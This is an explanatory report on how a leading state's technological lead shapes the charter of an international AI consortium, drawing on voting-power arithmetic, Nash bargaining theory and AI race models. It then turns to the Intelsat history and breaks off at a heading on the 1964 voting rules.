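# International AI consortia and how unequal power shapes their terms

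## What an international technology consortium is and what its founders must settle

An international technology consortium is a body through which several states jointly fund, build, own or control a technology under agreed rules. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is one, and Intelsat, which ran the global network of communications satellites, was another until its privatisation in 2001. The founding agreement, or charter, settles who belongs, votes, pays and gets the results. States seldom write it as equals. Often one of them, the leading state, has the most advanced capability in the technology. Its technological lead, measured in time, performance or control of scarce inputs, affects how much each side needs the other.

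### Why the question arises for AI

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means adjusting the numbers repeatedly, and this takes enormous amounts of computing capacity, or compute. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet.

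A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at the time, but people disagree about the exact definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with severe risk to public safety, and on the compute used in training, along with the view that the term is hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no compute threshold. California's law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below the threshold, so neither country counted.

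A small number of companies in the United States and China build nearly all the frontier models. The two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems, according to a UN scientific panel (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel*, 2026). Every other country has to govern what Schwab and colleagues call "companies it cannot license or tax".

Middle powers, the states with real AI resources that are not the United States or China, want access to AI models, influence over what the models are like, and safety, but getting one does not always bring the others. On access, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which calls these states bridge powers, describes a choice between dependency (adopting foreign models and accepting that the supplier can restrict them) and weakness (holding back and falling behind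 economically and militarily). Influence matters because a model's capabilities and many of its faults come from its training data and safety tuning, and a government that can only regulate use acts after these are in place. Safety is a concern because an accident or a misused model can do harm far from the country that built it. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out at length, doubts that a say in training is a realistic aim and holds that middle powers should concentrate on how people deploy models.

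Some proposals look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Definitions of AGI also vary. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires the system to match the most capable humans. The group's draft treaty, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adds that the system must do the work more cheaply than they do. The definition matters because the draft requires members to agree lasting terms within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI has arrived.

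### Arrangements that resemble a consortium

A treaty can forbid a technology without developing it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities. For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates developing and distributing systems from setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also treats an IAEA and an NPT for AI separately from an allied project, in which the United States and its partners would jointly pay for a computing cluster and train models on it.

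One charter can both set up a joint project and restrict its members. Members of Forethought's proposed project, for example, would promise not to train frontier models outside it. Ho and colleagues suggest a related bargain in which states accept restrictions in return for access to jointly held technology. Such an arrangement counts as a consortium if it gives members something they own or steer together.

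In a supply-chain club, states agree on who makes what and who may buy it, and each keeps its own firms. Leicht recommends roughly this to middle powers. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes a division of labour in which the United States builds the frontier models and its allies contribute supply-chain inputs, advanced manufacturing and data centres, some of them in exchange for access. The allies own no part of the models and have no vote. Any influence they have lasts only as long as the United States would struggle to replace them.

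A customer has less say than that. On 2 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic opened its Mythos 5 model, which has strong cybersecurity abilities, to organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company complied by disabling the model for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). European users had no vote on either decision. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add in *Access is Not Safety* (2026) that even with unbroken access, these users would have had no say in how the company trained the model, who oversaw it or how fast development went. The paper therefore calls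 for mid-sized economies to build models jointly.

Even a member with a seat on the board is still exposed to much the same order if all of the consortium's computers are in the leading state's territory. How much better off that member is than a customer depends on the charter's terms.

### The terms of a charter

Founders must settle eight matters. For each, the table lists a choice that would suit the leading state and one that would suit the other members.

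| Term | Favours the leading state | Favours the others |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and tiers | The leading state picks a few founders, and later members get restricted technical access. | Any state that accepts the rules can join with a founder's rights. |
| Votes and vetoes | Votes follow a measure on which the leading state scores highest, and its share has a guaranteed minimum. | Important decisions also need the consent of most member states, counted one by one. |
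| Funding | The others pay cash, while the leading state counts its existing laboratories as its contribution. | Members pay according to national income and can pay in electricity, chips or researchers' time. |
| Who does the work | A company from the leading state manages the project and awards the contracts. | Each member's firms get contracts in proportion to what that member pays. |
| Ownership of results | The leading state's contractor keeps the inventions and licenses them to the consortium. | The consortium owns everything, and each member has a permanent licence. |
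| Access | Members send queries to a model on the leading state's servers. | Each member holds a working copy of the weights. |
| Exclusion of rivals | Members promise not to build or buy a competing system. | Members may run national or regional systems alongside the joint one. |
| Exit and renegotiation | The terms stand until the leading state agrees to change them. | The charter expires on a fixed date, and a state that leaves keeps what it has already received. |

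A charter's terms have to be judged together. A state with 5% of the votes and a copy of the model's weights may be better placed than a state with 30% of the votes and only remote access to a model in someone else's data centre. A leading state can therefore be generous about votes, which newspapers report, and regain influence through the terms on access or contracting, which get little coverage.

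Several of the terms also involve trade-offs that don't depend on who leads. On membership, Forethought expects a small group to negotiate faster and share sensitive information more easily, while a larger one represents more of the people the technology affects. As a compromise, it suggests giving a few founders full technical access and a larger group less. On funding, Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so each extra contributor lowers the bill for the rest. The cost of running the model does grow with use, but each country can pay for its own use.

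Ownership terms are harder to write for AI than for most earlier technologies. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the leading laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets because a patent would require them to publish what they know. A clause that shares patents but not know-how, training methods and weights would therefore give the other members very little. Under the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly.

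Access creates a security problem. Ho and colleagues warn that a body set up to spread advanced AI may also spread its dangerous uses, because the same general-purpose model can serve both beneficial and dangerous ends, and every additional copy of the weights is another one to steal. A leading state that refuses to hand over copies may therefore be protecting its advantage, guarding against theft, or both, and the other members will have trouble telling which. To address this, Forethought's draft proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that no founder could decrypt them alone, provided this is technically feasible.

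Exit and renegotiation matter most when everyone expects the lead to change. Founders who cannot agree on lasting terms may sign an interim agreement, a temporary charter that commits them to negotiate a permanent one later. The other members then face a commitment problem, because a state that promises better terms in future may have no reason to keep its word once the balance of power has shifted. Much also depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would get with no agreement or after leaving.

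### How votes turn into control

Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, which the charter sets based on money, usage or some other measure. A supermajority is a required share of the vote above one half. A blocking share is enough of the vote to stop a decision.

Suppose three members hold 60, 25 and 15 votes. Under simple majority a decision needs 51 votes, so the largest member decides alone and the other two cannot change the result. Under a two-thirds rule a decision needs 67, so the largest member must find one partner. Either will do, since 60 + 25 = 85 and 60 + 15 = 75. Blocking a decision then takes 34 votes, which the largest member has alone and the two smaller members have only together, with 40.

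Raising the threshold further, to 80 votes, protects only one of the two small members. The largest and smallest members together have only 75 votes, so the largest needs the member with 25. Those two have 85 votes between them and can pass a decision on their own, so the smallest member loses all its power even though it still has 15 votes. It gets a veto only if the threshold is above 85.

Lockwood Payton cites a line of political science studies that measure this gap between votes and power, going back to Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik in 1954. Their index is based on every possible order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, one member's votes bring the total over the threshold. A member's power is the fraction of orders in which its votes do this. Three members can join in six orders, which give the following results.

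| Votes needed | Power of the 60-vote member | Power of the 25-vote member | Power of the 15-vote member | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | The largest |
| 67 | 67% | 17% | 17% | The largest |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 0% | The largest and the middle member |
| 86 or more | 33% | 33% | 33% | Any member |

The index treats every order as equally likely, so it assumes that no two members are especially likely to vote together. If the 15-vote member always sides with the largest, perhaps because it relies on that member for defence, the two-thirds rule does not restrain the largest member. How well a supermajority checks a leading state therefore depends on which partner that state would need and how hard that partner would be to persuade.

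High voting thresholds also have drawbacks. *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, finds every major voting system unsatisfactory, because rules that protect members' interests tend to hinder efficient decisions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey based on about 20 hours of work, summarises the usual trade-offs. Unanimity makes states willing to join but slows decisions. Weighted voting brings in powerful states but risks letting them exploit weaker ones. Only about a fifth of the intergovernmental organisations in one post-war dataset used weighted voting. The best-known example is probably the International Monetary Fund, where amendments need 85% of the votes and only the United States has enough to block one alone.

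### Evidence on how a lead shapes a charter

Abecassis and colleagues found no direct precedent for multinational development of frontier AI, so most of the evidence is indirect. Bargaining theory can predict which way a growing or shrinking lead should shift the terms, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows. But it cannot show whether real governments fit those assumptions or how large the shift will be.

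Historical cases involve real governments and sometimes include records of what the negotiators expected. But there are few, and each differs from AI in ways that could matter. Forethought notes that, compared with satellites, AGI would have larger benefits and more important military uses, governments have been less involved in developing it, and the United States depends more on its allies for the inputs. A single success also shows only that an arrangement is possible, not that it is likely. Comparisons across many organisations provide more cases, but they have a different problem. For instance, small organisations and those concerned with security more often require unanimity, but this pattern does not show the effect of the rule itself, because states choose their voting rules with their fears already in mind.

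Dealings over frontier AI since 2023 are the closest evidence on the question, because they can show who asked for what and what the leading state granted or withdrew. But they cover a short period and mostly concern access and trade, so they provide little evidence of how a jointly owned project would hold together. Written designs for such a project let a reader check whether the allocation of votes, money and model weights would produce the control that the designer intends. They are not evidence that any state would sign. Forethought's draft treaty, which is among the most detailed designs, describes itself as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

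## Bargaining theory: how a technological lead shapes terms, and how its effect changes

Suppose a joint AI project would be worth 100 a year to its members, with income, security and everything else they care about counted in one unit. The leading state could get 60 by working alone, and the other states could get 10 by working together without it. Cooperation creates a surplus of 30 over the 70 the two sides would have otherwise. Both sides gain from an agreement, but they disagree about how to divide the 30.

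### The split when the lead is fixed

*The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, gives the standard answer to how two sides divide the gains from a deal. Nash assumed that both negotiators are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he set three conditions. No other deal may leave both sides better off. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change the result. Two sides in identical positions must gain equally. The only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured from what that side would get without a deal.

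If the leader's share is x, the leader gains x − 60 and the others gain (100 − x) − 10, or 90 − x. The product (x − 60)(90 − x) is largest at x = 75, where each side gains 15. Whenever the sides can compensate each other in money, the solution gives each side its outside option plus half the surplus.

| Position | Leader alone | Others alone | Surplus | Leader's share | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
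| At the start | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| The others catch up | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| The lead widens | 80 | 5 | 15 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

In every row, the leader's share is 50 plus half the difference between the two outside options. A leader can therefore improve its terms by getting better at the technology or by making the others worse at it, for example by restricting the chips they can buy. The others can improve their terms by building national programmes, even ones they would rather not rely on.

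When the lead widens, the leader gets a larger share of the deal, but the surplus falls from 30 to 15. Slower decisions or a higher risk of theft, which a surplus of 30 could have outweighed, may now rule out an agreement.

Equal skill is a strong assumption. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), the economist Abhinay Muthoo explains that a side gets more if it is more patient or less averse to risk. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) also finds that the more risk-averse side gets less, in a model where tougher demands make a breakdown more likely. If advantages like these let the leader take two-thirds of the surplus, the split of 75 to 25 becomes 80 to 20. Muthoo expects rich countries to be more patient than poor ones in trade talks, and the same difference would usually favour the leader in AI. But a leader that urgently needs partners against a third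 state would do worse than in the table.

The kind of alternative also matters. Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which a negotiator takes by ending the talks for good, from an inside option, which the negotiator has while the talks continue. A house seller's outside option is another buyer's bid, and her inside option is living in the house in the meantime. In the usual models of offers and counter-offers, a threat to walk out changes the split only if walking out beats the deal already on the table. Two equally patient sides who earned nothing during the talks would normally split the 100 evenly. If the leader could get 60 by leaving, the others would concede 60 and keep 40, rather than the 25 they get in the first calculation. AI is closer to the first calculation, because the leading state's companies keep building and selling models while diplomats talk. The assumption about which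 kind of option the leader has is easy to overlook, but it changes the others' share by 15.

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy has compared international organisations to test the prediction that better outside options bring better terms.

### Other sources of power

Nash's first paper assumed that neither side could affect the other without its consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) relaxed this assumption by allowing threats. In international politics, a powerful state can also harm others by going ahead without them.

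In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber uses the term "go-it-alone power" for the ability of a few states to set up an institution that benefits them and takes away the status quo for outsiders. The outsiders then join because being left out has become worse, even if they would have preferred that the institution never existed. In one of Gruber's cases, Mexico could no longer keep its old trading conditions after Canada made a trade agreement with the United States, so it sought a North American agreement.

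In the example, suppose the leader and one close ally start the project alone. They draw engineers, chip supplies and customers away from the remaining states, whose outside option falls from 10 to 2. If the two founders can get 90 without the rest, admitting them adds only 8 to the combined total. Split equally, that gives the rest 4 on top of their outside option of 2, for a total of 6. They join voluntarily and gain by joining, but they are still worse off than before the project began. A long list of members is therefore poor evidence that a charter is fair. Gruber's claim is hard to prove in any particular case, though, because it depends on what a government would have preferred if the founders had not gone ahead.

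Stephen Krasner's article *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) is about choosing among deals that waste nothing. In the original example, any split of the full 100 that gives the leader between 60 and 90 leaves neither side worse off than it would be alone. Better information or a more efficient secretariat can help the parties reach that range, but Krasner argues that power determines where in the range they settle. Powerful states can determine who takes part, set rules such as who moves first, and change what the others would get from refusing. Nash's midpoint of 75 is the result when neither side has such advantages.

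Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains why the formal charter may understate the leader's share of control. Stone studied the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the European Union. He found that informal rules operate alongside the formal ones that give ordinary members a real say in routine business. These informal rules let the strongest state take over when it cares a great deal about a decision. The other members tolerate this because the strongest state could leave, and because it usually doesn't use this power. Members of an AI consortium would therefore need to know who supplies the staff, who sees information first and who can delay a shipment of chips.

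In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry explains why a dominant state might limit itself. After a major war, the winner has more power than it can expect to keep. It can use that power to extract concessions immediately, or accept limits on its own conduct in exchange for institutions that will still favour it when it is weaker. The weaker states agree because the limits protect them from domination and abandonment.

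Ikenberry and Stone partly disagree. The more easily a leader can override the rules informally, the less weaker states can rely on its promise of restraint, and the more they should ask for in exchange for accepting it. A leader that wants credit for binding itself must give up something it could not quietly take back, such as the only copy of a model or sole control of a data centre.

### When the lead changes

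Suppose the founders sign a charter that gives 75 to the leader and 25 to the others. Neither side has a reason to leave unless it could get more than its share without the other. As long as neither can, the charter survives, even if new negotiations would produce a different split.

If the others catch up and can get 25 alone, the charter's 25 is just enough to keep them in the consortium, although a fresh bargain would give them 40. Once they can get more than 25 alone, they will leave or insist on better terms. If the lead widens instead and the leader can get 80 alone, a charter that gives it 75 fails. The consortium can still survive, because the leader's 80 and the others' 5 add up to less than the 100 they can get together. Any new share for the leader between 80 and 95 would leave both sides better off than separating, so a renegotiation driven by the leader is more likely than a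 breakup.

Expectations about the lead therefore affect when a leader wants to sign an agreement and how long it wants the agreement to last. The next table shows the leader's total over two years if the lead changes after the first year.

| Leader's choice | Lead shrinks in year two | Lead grows in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Sign for one year, then bargain again | 75 + 60 = 135 | 75 + 87.5 = 162.5 |
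| Sign for two years on today's terms | 75 + 75 = 150 | 75 + 75 = 150 |
| Wait, then sign in year two | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 87.5 = 147.5 |

A leader does best with a long agreement signed early if it expects its lead to shrink, and with a short one that it can renew on better terms if it expects its lead to grow. If the others will accept only a long charter, a leader that expects its lead to grow loses slightly more by waiting than it gains over two years. If the wider lead lasts for a third year, waiting brings it 235 and the long charter 225, so it should wait. The others have the opposite interests, and an interim agreement like Intelsat's is one way for the two sides to sign before they agree about the future.

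The leader gains less from settling early than the table suggests if the others can see its decline coming. They would compare a two-year charter with two years outside it, in which they would get 10 and then 25. Nash's rule, applied to the two years together, gives the leader 135 and the others 65, the same as if they had bargained each year. A declining leader gains from a long charter only if the others underestimate their own prospects, need the technology now or doubt that a later offer will come. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that long deals are also harder to reach, because the longer the terms will last, the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones.

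#### The commitment problem

So far, joining has always made sense for the others. Even when the lead is widening, they get 12.5 inside the consortium and 5 outside. Joining may not make sense, however, if it weakens them.

Suppose membership requires the others to close their own laboratories and send their engineers to the leader. From the second year, the leader could get 90 alone and the others nothing, so a new bargain would give the others half of a surplus of 10. Joining therefore brings them 25 in the first year and 5 in every later year, while staying out brings 10 every year. Over four years, either choice gives them 40. Over five years, they get 45 by joining and 50 by staying out, so they refuse, even though the project would produce 100 a year against the 70 that the two sides would get separately. The leader would willingly promise them 15 a year permanently, but nothing would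 make it keep the promise.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the most dangerous version of this problem. A state that is losing ground may attack because its rival cannot commit to moderation once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes the breakdown to shifts in power that are large and fast compared with what the sides gain by avoiding a fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models by both scholars to AI. In its game, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and sends a signal about how it would behave. The rival does not know whether that state is restrained and must choose between preventive conflict and waiting to find out. A signal can help a restrained state only if an unrestrained one would lose too much by copying it.

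A consortium's members are unlikely to attack one another, but they can withhold the assets that make them useful. To persuade them to contribute, the charter has to protect their future outside option as well as their present share. For example, members might keep functioning laboratories at home or rely on technical safeguards that stop any one state from taking the model for itself.

#### The obsolescing bargain

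Even without a change in technology, a member can lose leverage by paying. Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a foreign company digs a mine, the host government needs the company's money and skill, so it offers generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or demand part ownership, and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

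The location of the consortium's assets determines which state is in the company's position. If the other members pay for data centres in the leading state's territory, the leader can revise the terms once their money is sunk. If the leader's companies build data centres abroad, the host governments gain some of that power.

The comparison with mining is limited because a mine keeps producing ore, while chips and models age quickly and their owner soon needs new ones. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries did not find the steady loss of company leverage typical of mining and oil. A host that seized an AI data centre would have a good facility for a few years but no supplier for the next one. Continuing contributions therefore protect any member, including the leader, better than a single large payment at the start.

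### What happens without an agreement

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to treating such contests as bargains over shares of a pie, because if the winner gains a sudden and very large advantage, there may be no meaningful share left for the loser. Formal models of technology races allow for this possibility. They also show the true value of the outside options, since a party that works alone does so while its rival does the same.

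If a race carries a one-in-two chance of a disaster that destroys everything, the leader's outside option falls from 60 to 30 and the others' from 10 to 5. If a consortium would remove the danger, the surplus is 65 and the split changes from 75–25 to 62.5–37.5. Shared danger makes agreement more valuable to everyone, but it weakens the leader's bargaining position more because the leader has more to lose. The terms shift this way only if the leader believes in the danger.

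#### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of teams racing to build AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

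Each team gives up safety until a slightly better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added danger. The result depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1, so that a full sacrifice of safety can offset the largest difference in capability:

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
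|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A larger lead makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions and still win. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust, both of which a consortium might do. The percentages depend on assumptions that no one has measured, including that the team with the best score always wins, so they are not forecasts.

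Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed that last assumption. In their model, two states compete, and a decisiveness parameter sets how reliably better performance produces victory. At low decisiveness, luck matters and cutting corners gains little, so both states are careful. As decisiveness rises, the race usually becomes more dangerous. When each side's capability is revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. In simulations with fairly high enmity, revealing capabilities reduces risk until decisiveness becomes high, then increases it.

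The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of a hidden technological gap. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress on intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give up the race. American planners believed they were behind and sped up their own program. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

#### Frustrated laggards

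A wide technological gap is not always safe, even when everyone can see it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

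A laggard with no real chance of winning waits, and one that is nearly level with the leader can also be careful. A laggard is dangerous when it is behind, could still win with the technology it has, and hates losing. It deploys early because its chances shrink with time, and the leader may then take more risk to finish first. If the laggard catches up, the total risk falls when enmity is high and the less advanced technology works fairly well, but rises when enmity is low or that technology works poorly.

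This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, where a state that is visibly too far behind cannot win and stops trying. Here, a state that is behind could still win by luck at any moment. If a state in second place in AI still has a reasonable chance of winning, a leader that pushes others further behind could improve its bargaining position but make itself less safe.

An experiment supports part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate pay but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe play to early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not to risk preferences alone. But the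 risk fell on the participant who took it, so the experiment does not test how people treat a disaster they would share with a rival.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can increase the total risk, because states deploy it more readily. In one example with low enmity, players always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, both hold back until one has caught up or mastered the technology. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous overall. Once everyone is deploying, further improvements reduce the danger.

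#### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when a leader would share knowledge to keep a laggard out of the race. In their model, two states can do research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches a transformative AI that benefits it and harms the other. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, the deal ends and both return to what they would have done without it.

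The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of finishing first. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

Whether both accept depends on the gap. If everyday AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out anyway. If everyday AI is worth more and the final prize is large, both may accept only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, the laggard refuses when it is one discovery behind, because it would rather try to win. The leader refuses when the gap is three or more, because it no longer fears the laggard. Both agree only at a gap of two. If everyday AI is valuable enough, they won't agree at any gap.

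Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is sometimes less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. With payments alone, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and rejoins the race earlier, and the leader, expecting that, may never start paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard's threat to resume racing credible. This is the commitment problem again, and the remedy is still to keep the weaker side's outside option from shrinking. Stafford and Trager mention remote access to the technology as another form of compensation. By the same logic, it would give a member income but little protection.

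Sharing lowers risk when it replaces the laggard's own experiments and the laggard is close enough to be a serious competitor but too far behind to prefer a race. It can raise risk when it turns a competitor with no chance into a capable but frustrated one, or when it makes a dangerous system just safe enough to deploy. The deal can still work if states do some research in secret, but it assumes they can agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge. That would be difficult for AI, because a training method may be worth more than a finished model.

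### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker that owns its technology. The leading American AI models, however, belong to companies, whose shareholders may value sales abroad more than a diplomatic advantage. A government can still bargain with export controls and licences, which is why Stafford and Trager treat private research as belonging to the state. But it would have to buy, compel or persuade the companies before it could put their model weights into a consortium. Part of the leader's share would then go to the companies, and a deal that benefits the country could fail because it does not benefit them.

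Other models include companies but no governments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that share a risk whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, the leading firm voluntarily pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, both firms race. Firms may therefore show some restraint without a treaty, in which case a consortium would add less.

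Domestic politics affects what a government can promise. Muthoo explains that negotiators who have made public commitments at home can get better terms, because backing down would hurt them politically. If both sides do this and their commitments clash, they may not reach a deal. This could easily happen if a leading government has told voters it will keep its lead and its partners have promised technological independence. Elections also change the commitment problem, because a government may sincerely intend to share results in ten years but can't control whether its successor does.

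In Nash's model, negotiators know everything relevant to the bargain, but real negotiators may not know who is ahead. Suppose the leader could get 80 alone, but the others believe it could get only 60. They offer 75, and when the leader refuses, they think it is bluffing. In Muthoo's account, delay that harms the negotiators is one way such information can come out. Models that AI companies use only internally make it harder to tell who is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), found that firms may race until disaster if they doubt each other's rationality. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

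A lead is hard to measure even when everyone can see it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the follower's calendar lag, six months in its scenario, from how long the leader could pause and still be ahead. The two differ if the follower works at a different speed from the leader. With a six-month lead, the leader might be able to pause for a year against a slow follower but only two months against a fast one, so its outside option would also depend on the follower's speed.

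Finally, states may reject terms that leave them better off because they regard them as illegitimate. Under Nash's rule, the others accept 12.5 because they would otherwise get 5, but a parliament might prefer 5 and its independence. Pride could be counted as part of the deal's value, but the theory would then predict much less. Secrecy also makes consent harder to obtain, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and so hinders public debate about the dangers. Every model here counts only the welfare of the parties racing or negotiating. This leaves out countries with no AI industry, which would share in a disaster but have nothing to withhold in negotiations.

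## Historical case: Intelsat and communications satellites

Intelsat began in much the position that the bargaining models describe. In 1964 the United States could put up a global network of communications satellites alone while its partners could not, and both sides expected the gap to close. They signed an interim agreement that gave the United States most of the votes, then replaced it in 1973 with a definitive agreement that gave it far fewer. Both texts survive, along with many internal US government papers, so researchers can compare the terms with what the negotiators thought they could get.

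### Why the United States chose partners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into space, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. But the United States was ahead in communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television between ground stations. Two days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. He accepted two of their proposals, a Moon landing and a global satellite system.

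Forethought gives three reasons why the system became international. The US government wanted a quick success. It wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union and loosen their ties with the former colonial powers. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States and had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite network. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Most of its traffic ran between America and Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, work with simpler ground stations and suited the diplomats and the armed forces.

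The Defense Department wanted a private owner, because it thought legislation would take too long, while the State and Justice Departments wanted a public one. Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three of its fifteen directors appointed by the President. The Act directed Comsat to build a global network in cooperation with other countries' organisations and, according to COMSAT (1978), to do so as fast as practicable.

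Comsat did not need foreign money. It raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964, and investors would have bought more. Two months later the founders' agreement, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), also put the cost of designing and building the satellites and their control equipment at $200 million. By then Comsat had already ordered the first satellite.

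The United States could launch satellites alone, but it needed foreign consent to use them for international calls. Other governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. Acting alone was therefore a worse option for the United States than its technical lead suggests.

### Keeping the talks small

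Within a month of the Act, the US government decided to keep the first negotiations out of the United Nations. It had sponsored the General Assembly resolution calling for satellite communications to be open to all nations, which the preamble to the 1964 agreement cites. But in a UN negotiation, the Soviet Union could have stalled the talks, and developing countries would probably have demanded one vote per country. According to Forethought, American officials also expected most opposition to come from European governments with cable and radio networks to protect, and preferred to deal with them directly.

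The United States timed its talks with the Soviet Union to limit the risk of Soviet participation. American diplomats had been proposing talks since February 1963, and Moscow agreed a year later. Documents in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show that the department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended waiting until June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along to make that risk minimal. When the two sides met in Switzerland, the American diplomat Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* that his side had explained why the United States would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

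The Europeans were harder to manage. Comsat wanted to negotiate with them one at a time, but the 22 governments in the European Conference on Satellite Communications replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". They had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology, so most of their remaining leverage came from staying united. The Americans agreed to negotiate with them as a group, but insisted on adding Canada, Japan and Australia to the talks as a counterweight.

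### The voting rules of 1964

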